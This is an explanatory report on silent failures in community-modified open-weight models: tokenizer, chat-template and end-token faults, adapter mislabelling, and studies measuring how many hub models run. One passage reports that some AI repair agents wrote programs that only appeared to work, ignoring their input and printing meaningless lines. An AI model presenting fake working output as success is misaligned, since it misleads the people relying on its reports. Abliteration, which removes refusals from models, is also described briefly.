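# Quality Control and Silent Breakage in Community-Modified Open-Weight Models

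## How community-modified models are made and shared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who alter one often publish the result as a derivative, which is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or direct editing of the parameters. People share derivatives through hubs, which are sites that host models for download. Hugging Face is the largest. Others include Alibaba's ModelScope and the registry behind Ollama, an application for running models on a personal computer. Publishers need an account but don't have to show that the model works, so most derivatives are tested only by their makers or not at all.

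Some of these models are faulty, but a faulty language model rarely crashes. It usually keeps writing fluent text that is somewhat worse, continues past where it should stop, or responds to a garbled version of what the user typed. Users can easily mistake this kind of silent failure for the model's ordinary quality if they have no working copy for comparison.

### What a repository holds

A hub stores each upload as a repository with a name such as Qwen/Qwen3-8B, which gives the publisher's account and then the model. Several repositories may hold the same model in different formats. A Hugging Face repository can contain model files, configuration files, tokenizer files, licence information and documentation (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). Six parts matter for a language model that holds conversations.

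| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | The trained parameters, several billion numbers in a mid-sized model. Each has a fixed place in the network. |
| Configuration | A short text file with the network's design: how many layers, how wide, how large a vocabulary. Software builds an empty network from it and then loads the weights. |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units (tokens) that a model reads, and turns its output back into text. The numbering has to match the one from training. |
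| Chat template | A short program that arranges the messages of a conversation, with markers for each speaker, into the exact format of the model's training text. |
| Generation settings | Defaults for producing an answer, such as how much randomness to allow in the choice of each token and which token ends the answer. |
| Model card | The description page, with a machine-readable header for the licence, the languages and the parent model. |

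Only the weights, configuration and tokenizer are needed to produce any text. If the weights do not fit the dimensions in the configuration, loading normally fails with an error message. A missing chat template or missing generation settings are harder to notice, because many programs substitute a default and continue. The model card is not needed to run the model, and many publishers skip it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found a card for 67% of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models they examined.

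Developers usually publish a model's weights, tokenizer, template and settings as separate files. GGUF, a format that many local applications read, packs them into one. This is convenient for the user, but whoever makes the GGUF file has to collect each part and write it in correctly.

### Four ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which takes a lot of memory, so companies and research groups do most of it for larger models. Hobbyists more often train an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights alone. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the adapted model computes with

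W′ = W + BA

up to a scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter with r = 16 has 131,072, less than 1% as many. The resulting file is small, but it is useless without the parent model. Its maker can either publish the adapter alone and leave users to find the right parent, or add BA into W and publish a complete set of weights. Adapters first became popular for images: Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe how online communities built libraries of artistic styles on top of the image generator Stable Diffusion after its release in 2022.

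Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest method is to take a weighted average of each parameter, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂. The models must have the same shape, and merging works best when they descend from the same parent. Because merging needs no training data and little computing power, hobbyists have long used it, and research groups use it too. *Darwin Family* (2026), for example, presents a line of reasoning models made entirely by merging.

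Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, too much for almost any home graphics card. A typical scheme divides the weights into blocks of 32, keeps one scale s for each block, and replaces each weight w with a small integer q such that w ≈ s·q. With 4-bit integers and a 16-bit scale, each weight takes an average of 4.5 bits, and the file shrinks to about 15 gigabytes. The rounding loses information, but people who quantize models expect the loss to be barely noticeable.

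Redistributors do most of this work. These accounts republish other people's models in other formats, and well-known ones include bartowski, mradermacher and Unsloth. Chipmakers also republish models to suit their own hardware. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, reports that NVIDIA and AMD each created more than 200 new model repositories in the year to July, more than any other company.

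Direct editing changes the weights by calculation instead of training. Its best-known form is abliteration, which aims to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Individual hobbyists publish most abliterated models, often under the label "uncensored", which some makers also use for fine-tunes with the same purpose. Hugging Face's metadata has no separate category for edited models. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew from this metadata contain fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges, so an edited model has to appear as one of these or with no stated relation to its parent.

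### From the developer to a local application

Makers often apply these methods one after another, each starting from somebody else's upload. Take Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 and which gathered more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the hub's autumn report. Suppose that a hobbyist wants a version that writes better fiction. (The hobbyist is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

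The hobbyist downloads the model, trains an adapter on a few thousand stories, adds it to the weights and uploads the result. Several things can be lost or changed in this first hand-over. The training software may have formatted the stories with a different chat template from Alibaba's or saved the tokenizer in a slightly altered form, and the hobbyist may forget to include the generation settings. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards also get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Any benchmark scores that Alibaba published describe the original model, and nobody has to rerun the benchmarks on the new one.

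Next, a redistributor runs a script that converts the upload to GGUF and quantizes it to several sizes for different amounts of memory. The script has to identify the network's design and the type of tokenizer, and copy the template. If the hobbyist left something out, the converted files will lack it too, or the script will fill in a value that may be wrong. Some redistributors load each file and try a conversation, but those who convert models in bulk have little time for this, and again nobody requires it.

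The user then opens a local application, searches for the model and picks a file that fits the computer's memory. Hugging Face lets visitors filter models by compatible application, including llama.cpp, LM Studio, Ollama and Jan. One application may use the template inside the file while another supplies its own. Applications can also apply their own randomness settings or limit the length of the conversation to save memory. Developers test their applications but can't test every model a user might load. If the stories come out badly, the user has no obvious way to tell whether the fault lies with Alibaba's model, the hobbyist's training, the conversion or the application.

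The most common licences do not require publishers to test their models. Laufer and colleagues found that permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of all licences that publishers report. Both offer the work "as is" and disclaim any warranty, so a publisher does not breach the licence by releasing a model without ever running it.

Real chains can be longer than this one. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations came directly from IBM's base model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from one of those two and could inherit a fault from it. A conversion can also be made from another conversion. In one August 2026 listing on Hugging Face, the stated parent of a Qwen3.8-27B version for Qualcomm's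 Hexagon processors is Unsloth's GGUF file rather than Alibaba's release.

Converted copies of a model often get more downloads than the original. *Darwin Family* reports that, up to April 2026, the official repositories for its merged models had about 33,000 downloads, while bartowski's GGUF versions had 45,700 and versions by mradermacher and others had 17,900. About two thirds of the downloads were therefore of third-party files. Popularity is not much help in judging such files. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes Hugging Face models popular, found that quantized models were more common among those with few likes. It suggests that people download them as ready-to-run versions of a model they already know, without rating the copy itself.

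### The size of the ecosystem

Erfan and colleagues counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face in July 2026. Of these, 100,576 dated from 2022 and 1,145,805 from 2025. 凤凰网 reports that the total had passed 3 million by the start of December, and that users had created about 2 million new repositories (models, datasets and small applications) in the first ten months of the year. The site had more than 18 million users in September, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

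Derivatives account for a large part of this growth. The advisory firm Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 added each day, and 82,506 based on Google's models. By December the Qwen figure exceeded 170,000. Counts like these depend on a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, and nobody verifies the tag. They also depend on which models are excluded. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Qwen's share of new derivatives at 69% in February 2026, but it excludes GGUF files and other re-uploads for local use, and anything with five downloads or fewer.

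Most repositories have hardly any users. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Downloads are clearly concentrated in a few repositories, but the exact proportions are uncertain. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, whereas the summer figures imply only about 426,000 a year later. Lifetime totals do not fall, so unless publishers deleted hundreds of thousands of models in between, the two sources must count downloads differently.

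Longpre and colleagues come closest to measuring how many downloads go to derivatives. They used Hugging Face's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. Trained annotators classified 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Those models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The table gives the share of their downloads that went to models made with each method.

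| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar light fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One model can fall under several methods, so the rows can't be added together. The combined share of the three in 2025 is between 12.2%, if they overlap completely, and 22.3%, if they don't overlap. Full fine-tunes by third parties would add to this, and the table has no row for direct editing. The table also covers only the most popular models, and derivatives may well take a larger share of the less popular half. Longpre and colleagues found that three repackaging accounts (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old across the whole hub.

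These shares cover all kinds of models, and text generators received only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads in the annotated sample. Download counts also don't measure use directly. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software tests download some small models repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one to the count.

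## What it means for a shared model to be broken

Whether a shared model is broken depends on the program that runs it and the use for which its publisher offers it. A program has to load the model file, pass text to it and turn the output back into words, so the same file can work in one application and fail in another. An upload is broken for a given program and use if it can't be put to that use when run in that program.

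A broken model can be told apart from a weak one by comparing it with the same model in a set-up known to work, since a very small model writes poor code even when everything around it works. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, applied such a standard to 305 files for code-capable models in the official Ollama registry. Patodiya counted a file as non-functional if it solved at most 2 of 15 screening problems, when less compressed versions of the same model typically solved at least 8, and then solved fewer than 10% of a full set of 164 problems.

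A model file can be broken without being corrupted. Patodiya took five files that had solved none of the 164 problems, rebuilt them from the developers' original weights with the same quantization settings, and got exactly the same numbers. The failures came from the quantization recipe itself, not from an error in making or storing the files.

### Five conditions

People use "broken" for several different conditions, which call for different tests.

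| Condition | Example | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not load | A weight file is missing, or the program does not support the network's design. | An error message |
| Loads but is incomplete | The upload has no chat template, or a classifier numbers its answers without a key. | Output that runs on or makes no sense without the missing part |
| Runs but answers wrongly | Compression has damaged the weights, or the software computes a layer incorrectly. | Anything from slightly worse text to nonsense |
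| Works but is not what its label says | A "coding" adapter leaves its parent model unchanged. | Ordinary answers from a model other than the expected one |
| Works but is malicious | The repository includes code that steals passwords when the model loads. | Ordinary answers |

One upload can fit several of these descriptions. A malicious model may do everything its publisher promises, so it counts as broken only if that promise includes not tampering with the user's computer.

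A model can be accurate but incomplete. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Of these, 23% returned labels like "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1" with no indication of which sentiment each one stood for. Users have to work out what the labels mean by testing the model on sentences whose sentiment they already know.

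A shared model's label can be wrong even if nobody lied. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports on a Hugging Face adapter that was listed as a coding specialist for Meta's Llama 3.1 but changed almost nothing. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all its changes to the parent model's weights, was 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for four adapters that the researchers accepted. On each of ten short prompts, the model's first choice of next token was the same with and without the adapter. The maker may well have trained it in good faith and never compared it with the parent.

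Even an adapter that changes the parent model may not have the effect its name suggests. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that adapters labelled as instruction-tuned repeatedly, though not always, failed to improve scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check were followed. One adapter brought large gains on numerical tasks but none on IFEval.

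### Borderline cases

Suppose a publisher uploaded a model in 2023 with example code that calls a library function the developers have since removed. The code still works with the old version of the library but crashes with the current one, although nobody has changed the uploaded files. Whether the upload is broken therefore depends on the library version. A publisher who states the required version has arguably done enough, since the user can install it.

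In *Understanding the Executability of Example Code in Hugging Face Model Cards*, Yao and Zhao (2026) ran the examples from 291 model cards and found that 65.98% failed. They trace the failures mainly to undocumented packages and versions, examples that assume a particular computer set-up, and later changes in the libraries. Because libraries keep changing, a model that passed a test on the day of upload could fail a year later.

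Base models can also be mistaken for broken ones. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a quiz question with four more quiz questions. It is working as intended, since developers publish base models mainly for fine-tuning. But if a redistributor published the same weights under a name ending in "chat", the copy would be mislabelled.

Adapters raise the same problem, because an adapter is only right for the parent model it was trained on. Aharon and colleagues found one whose Hugging Face page described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, while its configuration file listed the earlier Llama 3 as its parent. It loads into either model because they share a design. When they added it to a merge of four other adapters on Llama 3.1, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. This result doesn't show that the adapter is faulty when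 used with Llama 3.

Someone may merge two badly matched models as a joke, to see what nonsense comes out, and say so on the model card. That upload isn't broken, because it does what its maker says it does. But if a redistributor's script converts the model and drops the explanation, the copy is broken for its users, because it looks like an ordinary model.

A hub's own page can have a similar effect. The Hugging Face user mishig states in *GLM-5.2 (mock model card)* that the repository is a mock-up meant to show how far a model card's formatting can be pushed. The page still displays the usual commands for serving the model with SGLang and Docker. This repository should count in a survey of whether repositories run, but not in one of how often publishers release faulty models.

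### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if the software stops with an error message, and silent if it keeps running. Failures to load are nearly always loud. Incomplete, wrong, mislabelled and malicious models mostly fail silently, so a check that only loads the model will pass them. *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT_1.py*, by the Hugging Face employee ariG23498, is such a check for a Baidu language model. The script tries to load the model, without generating any text, and records "Everything was good" if no error occurs.

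Some silent failures are obvious to anyone who reads the output. Patodiya asked several compressed versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, for a function that returns the length of a string. The most compressed version produced unrelated words until it reached the length limit. A less compressed one introduced the function, wrote its first line and a description of what it should do, but left out the code to do it. A user could easily attribute the second answer to the limitations of a small model. Neither version solved any of the 164 problems, though both produced text at normal speed.

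*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that looked like a perfect result. The researchers were testing whether language models use later text when they process earlier text, which a model that writes one token at a time must not do. Their test runs a model on two sequences that differ only in the last token and compares the model's internal numbers at every earlier position. In a correct model the difference is zero. Three checkpoints of Falcon-H1, a model family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, gave exactly zero at every layer. They had loaded without stopping, and their output scores were plausible in size and varied from position to position.

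Kim and colleagues also ran a positive control, which is a test on cases where the right answer is known to be "fault". They deliberately made a layer leak later text into earlier positions, using eight kinds of leak at three depths, for 24 trials per model. On eight other models, the test found all 192 inserted faults and identified the right layer each time. On the Falcon-H1 checkpoints, it found none. Kim and colleagues then compared these checkpoints' outputs at the last position, where the two inputs differed, and found that they were also identical. The models' outputs did not depend on their input at all, so the test could not have found a difference whether or not the models had a fault.

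The files were probably fine. While loading them, the software had displayed warnings that some optional fast routines were missing and that it had skipped some compiled extensions as incompatible. Kim and colleagues did not establish whether either problem was the cause, and they do not claim that the models are faulty. They later verified that Falcon-H1 did respond to its input. A person chatting with the inert version would have noticed the problem quickly, but an automated check for error messages or implausible numbers would have passed it.

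The same audit also found a fault in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard Python library for running models. In version 5.7.0, the code for two model families, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, summed a set of values along the wrong axis, which let later text influence earlier positions. The fault appears only in texts longer than one processing block (256 tokens for the Zamba2 model and 128 for the Nemotron-H model), so a user who tried either model on a few short prompts would have seen nothing wrong. It also appears only in the code that the library uses when the optional fast routines are absent. Kim and colleagues could not test the fast routines. Correcting the faulty lines removed the leak completely, with no change to the weights.

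### How many popular models run

Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, carried out the largest test of whether models on Hugging Face run at all. They collected 2,250,578 models in February 2026 and kept those with more than 48,754 downloads, the average among models downloaded at least once. They then removed models larger than 16 gigabytes and those that require users to accept an outside service agreement. That left 8,378 models, less than 0.4% of the collection.

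For 5,444 of these, Transformers offers a standard shortcut called a pipeline, which needs little more than the name of the model and the task. The models cover 22 tasks, such as classifying images and generating text. Li and colleagues copied the code and the list of required packages from Hugging Face's documentation, ran each model on a graphics card, and then tried to fix the failures in stages. The table shows the share of models that ran after each stage, averaged over tasks.

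| Stage | Models running |
| --- | --- |
| Documented code and packages | 69.3% |
| Same code, with missing packages supplied | 88% |
| AI agents patch the code | 96.1% |
| AI agents write new code where patching failed | 97.3% |

Li and colleagues read the error messages for each task, worked out by hand which packages the documentation had left out, and installed them. The average failure rate fell from 30.7% to 12% without any changes to the repositories or the code. About three fifths of the failures therefore came from the environment, meaning the software installed on the test machine. Anyone who counted broken repositories after the first run would have blamed many publishers for gaps in Hugging Face's own installation instructions.

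The agents' repairs also changed the code around a model rather than its weights. A typical patch added a missing configuration value that the code expected. However, some of the agents' programs only appeared to work. One ignored its input and printed a few meaningless lines, and a program can also load the wrong model. Li and colleagues wrote a filter that traces the flow of data through each program to check that the program loads the right model, runs it on the input and builds the answer from the model's output. The filter flagged 91 of 481 programs for pipeline models, which lowered the final figure from 97.3% to 95.6%. A human expert judged 24 of those 91 valid, so the true figure lies between the two percentages.

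The other 2,934 models have no ready-made pipeline, so the agents had to write a program for each from its files and documentation. They succeeded for 97.27% of the 1,353 models with the Transformers tag and 86.08% of the 1,581 without it. The filter cut the first figure to 88.5%, but it was again too strict. Restoring the 48 programs that the expert found valid would raise the figure to about 92%. Li and colleagues did not report filtered results for the models without the tag.

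The language model that drove the repair agents cost only $37.26 for the tagged models and $134.54 for the untagged ones, or about 3 and 9 cents per model. A general-purpose coding agent, mini-swe-agent, cost $36.65 for the tagged models and $53.60 for the untagged ones, but it got fewer of them running (93.05% and 73.12%). These totals exclude computing time and the human work of finding missing packages. Li and colleagues don't report the language model cost for the 5,444 pipeline models.

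Li and colleagues test only whether a model runs. They describe a further check, in which a person or a language model would compare the outputs with expected answers, but they have not yet applied it, so their percentages of working models include any that run but answer wrongly. The sample also provides little evidence about community derivatives of large language models, because it consists of very popular models of all kinds and the size limit excludes most models with more than about 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

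Yao and Zhao's result looks much worse, with about 34% of examples running, compared with 69.3% for Li and colleagues. Yao and Zhao ran the example code that publishers had put on their own model cards, while Li and colleagues ran Hugging Face's standard code. Yao and Zhao also found that failures became more common as models got larger, and Li and colleagues had removed the largest models.

### Why the overall rate is unknown

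No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked the answers of a random sample of community fine-tunes, merges and quantized uploads, so the overall rate of broken models is unknown.

Aharon and colleagues come closest. They searched Hugging Face for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shuffled the results and took 40 for each. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded. Of those 62, 41 were listed with a different parent model from the one being tested, and 11 had a norm below 1.0, which Aharon and colleagues treat as too small to matter. Six of the 80 (7.5%) passed.

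That does not mean that 92.5% of adapters are broken, because most of the rejected ones named another parent, often an earlier version of Mistral's model, and may work well with it. The limit of 1.0 is also debatable. One accepted adapter had a norm of 1.07 and lowered the parent's GSM8K score by about 5 percentage points, so an adapter just under the limit might have a real effect too. The share below the limit varied by parent, from none of the loadable adapters for Llama-3.2-3B to 29% for Llama-3.1-8B. The sample was not fully random, because Hugging Face's search ranking determined which adapters could enter it. The least ambiguous figure is that 18 of 80 adapters, or 22.5%, did not load, but this covers only one kind of derivative and the most obvious kind of failure.

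*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes a pool of 958 user-made adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The pool excludes adapters whose dimensions did not fit the stated parent or whose weights were abnormally large or not numbers. The paper calls these problems "occasional" but gives no count. Kadasi and colleagues had to exclude about 4% of their sentiment models because of errors during evaluation. Patodiya also tested 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. Twenty worked, and the other two worked once they had the right chat template, but the sample is too small and too skewed toward popular files to establish a general rate of breakage.

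Any failure rate would also depend on what one counts. Patodiya found seven non-functional files among the 305 in the Ollama registry, or 2.3%. The seven are compressed versions of three of the 35 models tested, so 8.6% of the models had at least one bad file. Patodiya prefers the second figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 22.4%, because versions of one model tend to fail together. One of the seven files, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, also exists on Hugging Face under three other accounts with identical weights, so it is four failures if one counts repositories but only one if one counts distinct models.

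Counting by downloads can change the answer even more. In the summer figures for Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. If all the remaining repositories were broken, 98.5% of repositories would be faulty, but only 0.8% of downloads would be affected. Downloads were even more lopsided among the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues studied, where the top 100 of 1,207 models received over 99.99% of the total.

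The right count depends on its purpose. A hub that wants to know how many uploads it would have to flag needs the rate per repository. The rate per distinct model is better for judging how reliably a method such as merging or quantization works, and the rate per download comes closest to how often users meet a faulty model. A single random sample would serve these purposes badly, because only about 15 of every 1,000 repositories on Hugging Face belong to the group that receives nearly all the downloads. A useful study would have to sample popular and obscure models separately.

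## Faults in tokenizers, chat templates and configuration files

The tokenizer, chat template and configuration files determine what input a model receives and when it stops generating text, so a mistake in one of them can make a model answer badly even when its weights are sound. Two of the community files that Patodiya tested needed only the right chat template to work.

### From a conversation to an answer

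A language model takes a list of token numbers and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The application does the rest, using the other files in the repository:

1. The chat template joins the messages into one string, with markers at the start and end of each.
2. The tokenizer converts the string to token numbers.
3. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from these numbers.
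4. The application picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the model again. It stops when it picks a token that the settings list as an end token, or when it reaches a length limit.
5. The tokenizer turns the new numbers back into text, and a parser separates the answer from any hidden reasoning or requests to use a tool.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) shows the tokenizer of SmolLM3-3B, one of the company's own models, turning "Hello world" into the numbers 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for "world" together with the space before it. The tokenizer first standardizes the text, then cuts it into rough chunks, then splits each chunk into tokens by rules learned from a large body of text, and finally adds any special tokens. Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary can still produce different numbers for the same text if they differ at one of these stages.

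Most of these faults are silent because the model cannot detect a wrong token ID. Each ID selects one row from a table of trained weights, so any list of valid IDs produces some answer.

Chat template markers are especially easy to get wrong. Developers usually train a chat model on conversations in which each marker is a single token. If an application uses another model family's markers, the tokenizer may have no single token for each one and will split them into ordinary punctuation and letters. The model then receives one continuous document with odd strings in it. It may extend the user's question instead of answering it, or answer and then write the user's next message.

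### A two-message example

Suppose an application runs a model from Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family. It sends a system message, which holds standing instructions, and then a question from the user. The system message has two lines, "Answer in one sentence." and "Use plain words." The table shows the prompts that a correct template and an outdated one produce, with the markers described in words.

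| Part of the prompt | Correct template | Outdated template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Start-of-text marker, turn-opening marker, the word "system", line break | The same |
| Instructions | Answer in one sentence. (line break) Use plain words. | `[{'type': 'text', 'text': 'Answer in one sentence.\nUse plain words.'}]` |
| Change of speaker | Turn-closing marker, line break, turn-opening marker, the word "user", line break | The same |
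| Question | What is a tokenizer? | The same |
| Ending | Turn-closing marker, line break, turn-opening marker, the word "model", line break | The same |

The difference arises because some applications store a message as a plain string, while others store it as a list of parts so that it can combine text and images. A correct template prints the text of each part, but the outdated one prints the list itself, in programming notation.

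The model still receives every word of the instructions, in the right place and between the right markers, but with 30 characters of added notation and a backslash and the letter n where the line break should be. With two short lines this may do no harm. A real system prompt can run to several pages with headings and lists, and the outdated template would put all of it on one line that looks like data from a program. A capable model will probably still follow most of it, so people who read only the answers have little reason to suspect the prompt.

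*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports a chat template fault in a comparison of two official models with abliterated derivatives from the account huihui-ai. The study tested whether removing refusals also shifts unrelated judgements, and found that it did. Each of the four models made 5,400 forecasts about share prices, and the two models in each pair were supposed to get identical prompts. But huihui-ai's repository for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it contained an older template than Google's, and in a first run the older template wrapped the system prompt in list notation.

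Fafuła found the fault by comparing the files in each pair of repositories and checking the rendered prompts against the token count logged for each request. Fafuła then discarded the run, made the server use Google's template, and collected all of the derivative's forecasts again. The paper gives no separate results for the discarded run but mentions that the main effect was stronger in the rerun. The old template may therefore have weakened the measured effect, although forecasts also vary by chance between runs.

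A template can differ from the original without being faulty. huihui-ai's derivative of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 also came with a different template, but it produced exactly the same prompts as Alibaba's for the messages in this study. Fafuła concludes that such artifacts are the rule in studies of community models. The evidence is thin, consisting of one faulty template in two derivatives and an earlier pilot study whose two models had been compressed with different software.

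### Missing, outdated and altered templates

Some uploads lack a chat template. In the Hugging Face discussion *Include chat template*, users asked Mistral to add one to the official GGUF release of its reasoning model Magistral. One user had tried Unsloth's copy instead and found that it mostly worked but did not separate the model's reasoning from its final answer.

Running a chat model without a template can have severe effects that are easy to misread. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), bypassing the template of Gemma 4 31B made its output degenerate. A count of refusal phrases then changed by 52.5 points, at least three times as much as any measure based on the content of the answers. Smaller deviations can matter too. Mistral acknowledges in a guide to its tokenizers that users of its first models got better results with custom templates that changed the spaces around the markers. It now points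 developers to its own library, mistral_common, as the reference.

Templates also go out of date. A GGUF file keeps the template its maker wrote into it, so users get later corrections only if they download the file again or replace the template themselves. For example, a file history on a Palo Alto Networks site shows that Unsloth's Daniel Han added an official template update to a set of Gemma 4 files on 18 July 2026.

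A template can also change between hubs, even when the file in the repository is correct. In May 2026 an Ollama user noticed that many models behaved oddly and investigated one of them, bartowski's GGUF version of Gemma 4 26B. The user describes the findings in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*. The GGUF file contained the long Gemma 4 template, which Hugging Face displayed on the model's page. But Hugging Face also serves GGUF files to Ollama through a separate address that imitates Ollama's registry, and the template served there was only 159 bytes long.

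The short template can render a system message, a user's message and the opening of the model's reply. It has no place for tool descriptions, tool results or the setting that turns reasoning on. It prints the start-of-text marker only if there is a system message, though an application may add the marker itself. A user who tested the model with a simple question would probably have seen a normal answer.

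The likely cause is that the templates are written in different languages. Hugging Face and GGUF templates use Jinja, while Ollama's use Go's template language, so a template has to be converted or replaced with a ready-made one. In a long reply in the thread, a forum member argues that Hugging Face's conversion fell back on a generic template. This fits what the user found, but it is an inference, not a diagnosis by Hugging Face. The version of Gemma 4 in Ollama's own library did not seem to have the problem, because Ollama builds its prompts with code written for that model family.

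The downloaded file still contained the full template, although the user had first wondered whether redistributors such as bartowski had made a configuration error. Someone who ran the file in Ollama and reported a broken upload would have blamed the wrong party, and bartowski could have checked the file and found nothing to fix.

### Wrong end tokens in Phi-4

Developers ship faults of this kind too. In January 2025 Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth reported several in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft had just released. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) describes three.

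The first concerned the end token. Phi-4's vocabulary has one token that closes a message and another that closes a whole document. Microsoft had fine-tuned the model to end its messages with the message-closing token, but the tokenizer settings named the document-closing token as the end token. An application that relied on these settings did not recognize the end of a message, so it printed the message-closing token as text and carried on. Simon Willison, a software developer, recalls in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen such tokens at the end of Phi-4's answers a few days earlier.

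The second problem affected people who trained derivatives. Training software processes several texts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. It then ignores the padding when it measures the model's errors. Phi-4's settings also used the document-closing token for padding. Software that ignored every padding token therefore ignored the real end tokens too, so the model was not trained to stop. A derivative trained this way could generate text endlessly. Correcting the settings later would not repair it, because the fault would be in its weights.

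The padding mistake is apparently common. *Tokenicer* is a program that repairs tokenizer settings, and its developers state that many released models wrongly use their end token for padding.

The third problem was that the chat template always added the marker that opens the model's turn. Most serving programs are designed for templates that add it only on request.

How much the faults lowered Phi-4's scores is unclear. Windows Report's *Microsoft's latest Phi-4 is plagued by at least 4 bugs* reports that they reduced accuracy by roughly 5% to 10%. In its own post, Unsloth reports only that its repaired version scored as well as Microsoft's or better on a public leaderboard, and did better on a user's multiple-choice test. Unsloth had also converted the model to the architecture of Meta's Llama, so the leaderboard comparison does not isolate the effect of the repairs.

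Microsoft tested the proposed changes before adopting them. In the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, an employee explained that the team was running extra tests to make sure the model lost no capability. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user complained that Microsoft had taken almost a month, and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update.

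The faults had also spread to derivative models. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes* [sic], someone asked the maker of an abliterated Phi-4 to adopt the corrections. The maker replied that they had done so but had not yet had a chance to verify the result.

Microsoft's repair seems to have caused a new fault. A later proposal on the page for Microsoft's *phi-4* reports that the model sometimes answers correctly and then writes unrelated text until it reaches the length limit. According to the proposal, Phi-4 ends many short answers with the document-closing token. After "The capital of France is Paris.", it gives that token a probability of 0.72 and the message-closing token 0.27. The generation settings originally listed both as end tokens, but the repair left only the message-closing one. An application that always picks the most probable token would therefore pick the document-closing token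 here and continue generating text.

The person who made the proposal got the same runaway output with two versions of Transformers and two of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Restoring the second end token made generation stop cleanly. In the earlier discussion, the Microsoft employee had mentioned a related risk, which was that the model had seen the document-closing token in its first phase of training. The difficulty arises partly because a repository can define the end token in three places: the tokenizer settings, the model configuration and the generation settings. These can contradict one another, and the fault a user sees may depend on which file the application reads.

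### Tokenizers that split text differently

For years, Hugging Face's Transformers library had two versions of most tokenizers, a "slow" one in Python and a "fast" one in Rust. They were supposed to give identical results, but Hugging Face concedes that they sometimes behaved differently, "leading to subtle bugs".

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model that the company Tilde built mainly for Nordic and Eastern European languages. On the model card for *TildeOpen 30b*, Tilde instructs users to turn off the fast tokenizer. But the sample code that Hugging Face automatically displays at the top of the same page omits this setting. Anyone who copies the code gets the Transformers library's default, which was the fast tokenizer in older versions.

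In *I wasted days on a GPU node on a bug*, the Hugging Face user martinsu describes fine-tuning TildeOpen with the fast tokenizer, although Tilde had trained the model with the slow one. As a result, a token for an empty byte appeared between almost every pair of other tokens, and no error message explained it. Users can't always turn off the fast tokenizer, because Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for serving models, always uses it. If a repository doesn't contain a fast tokenizer, the software generates one from the slow version.

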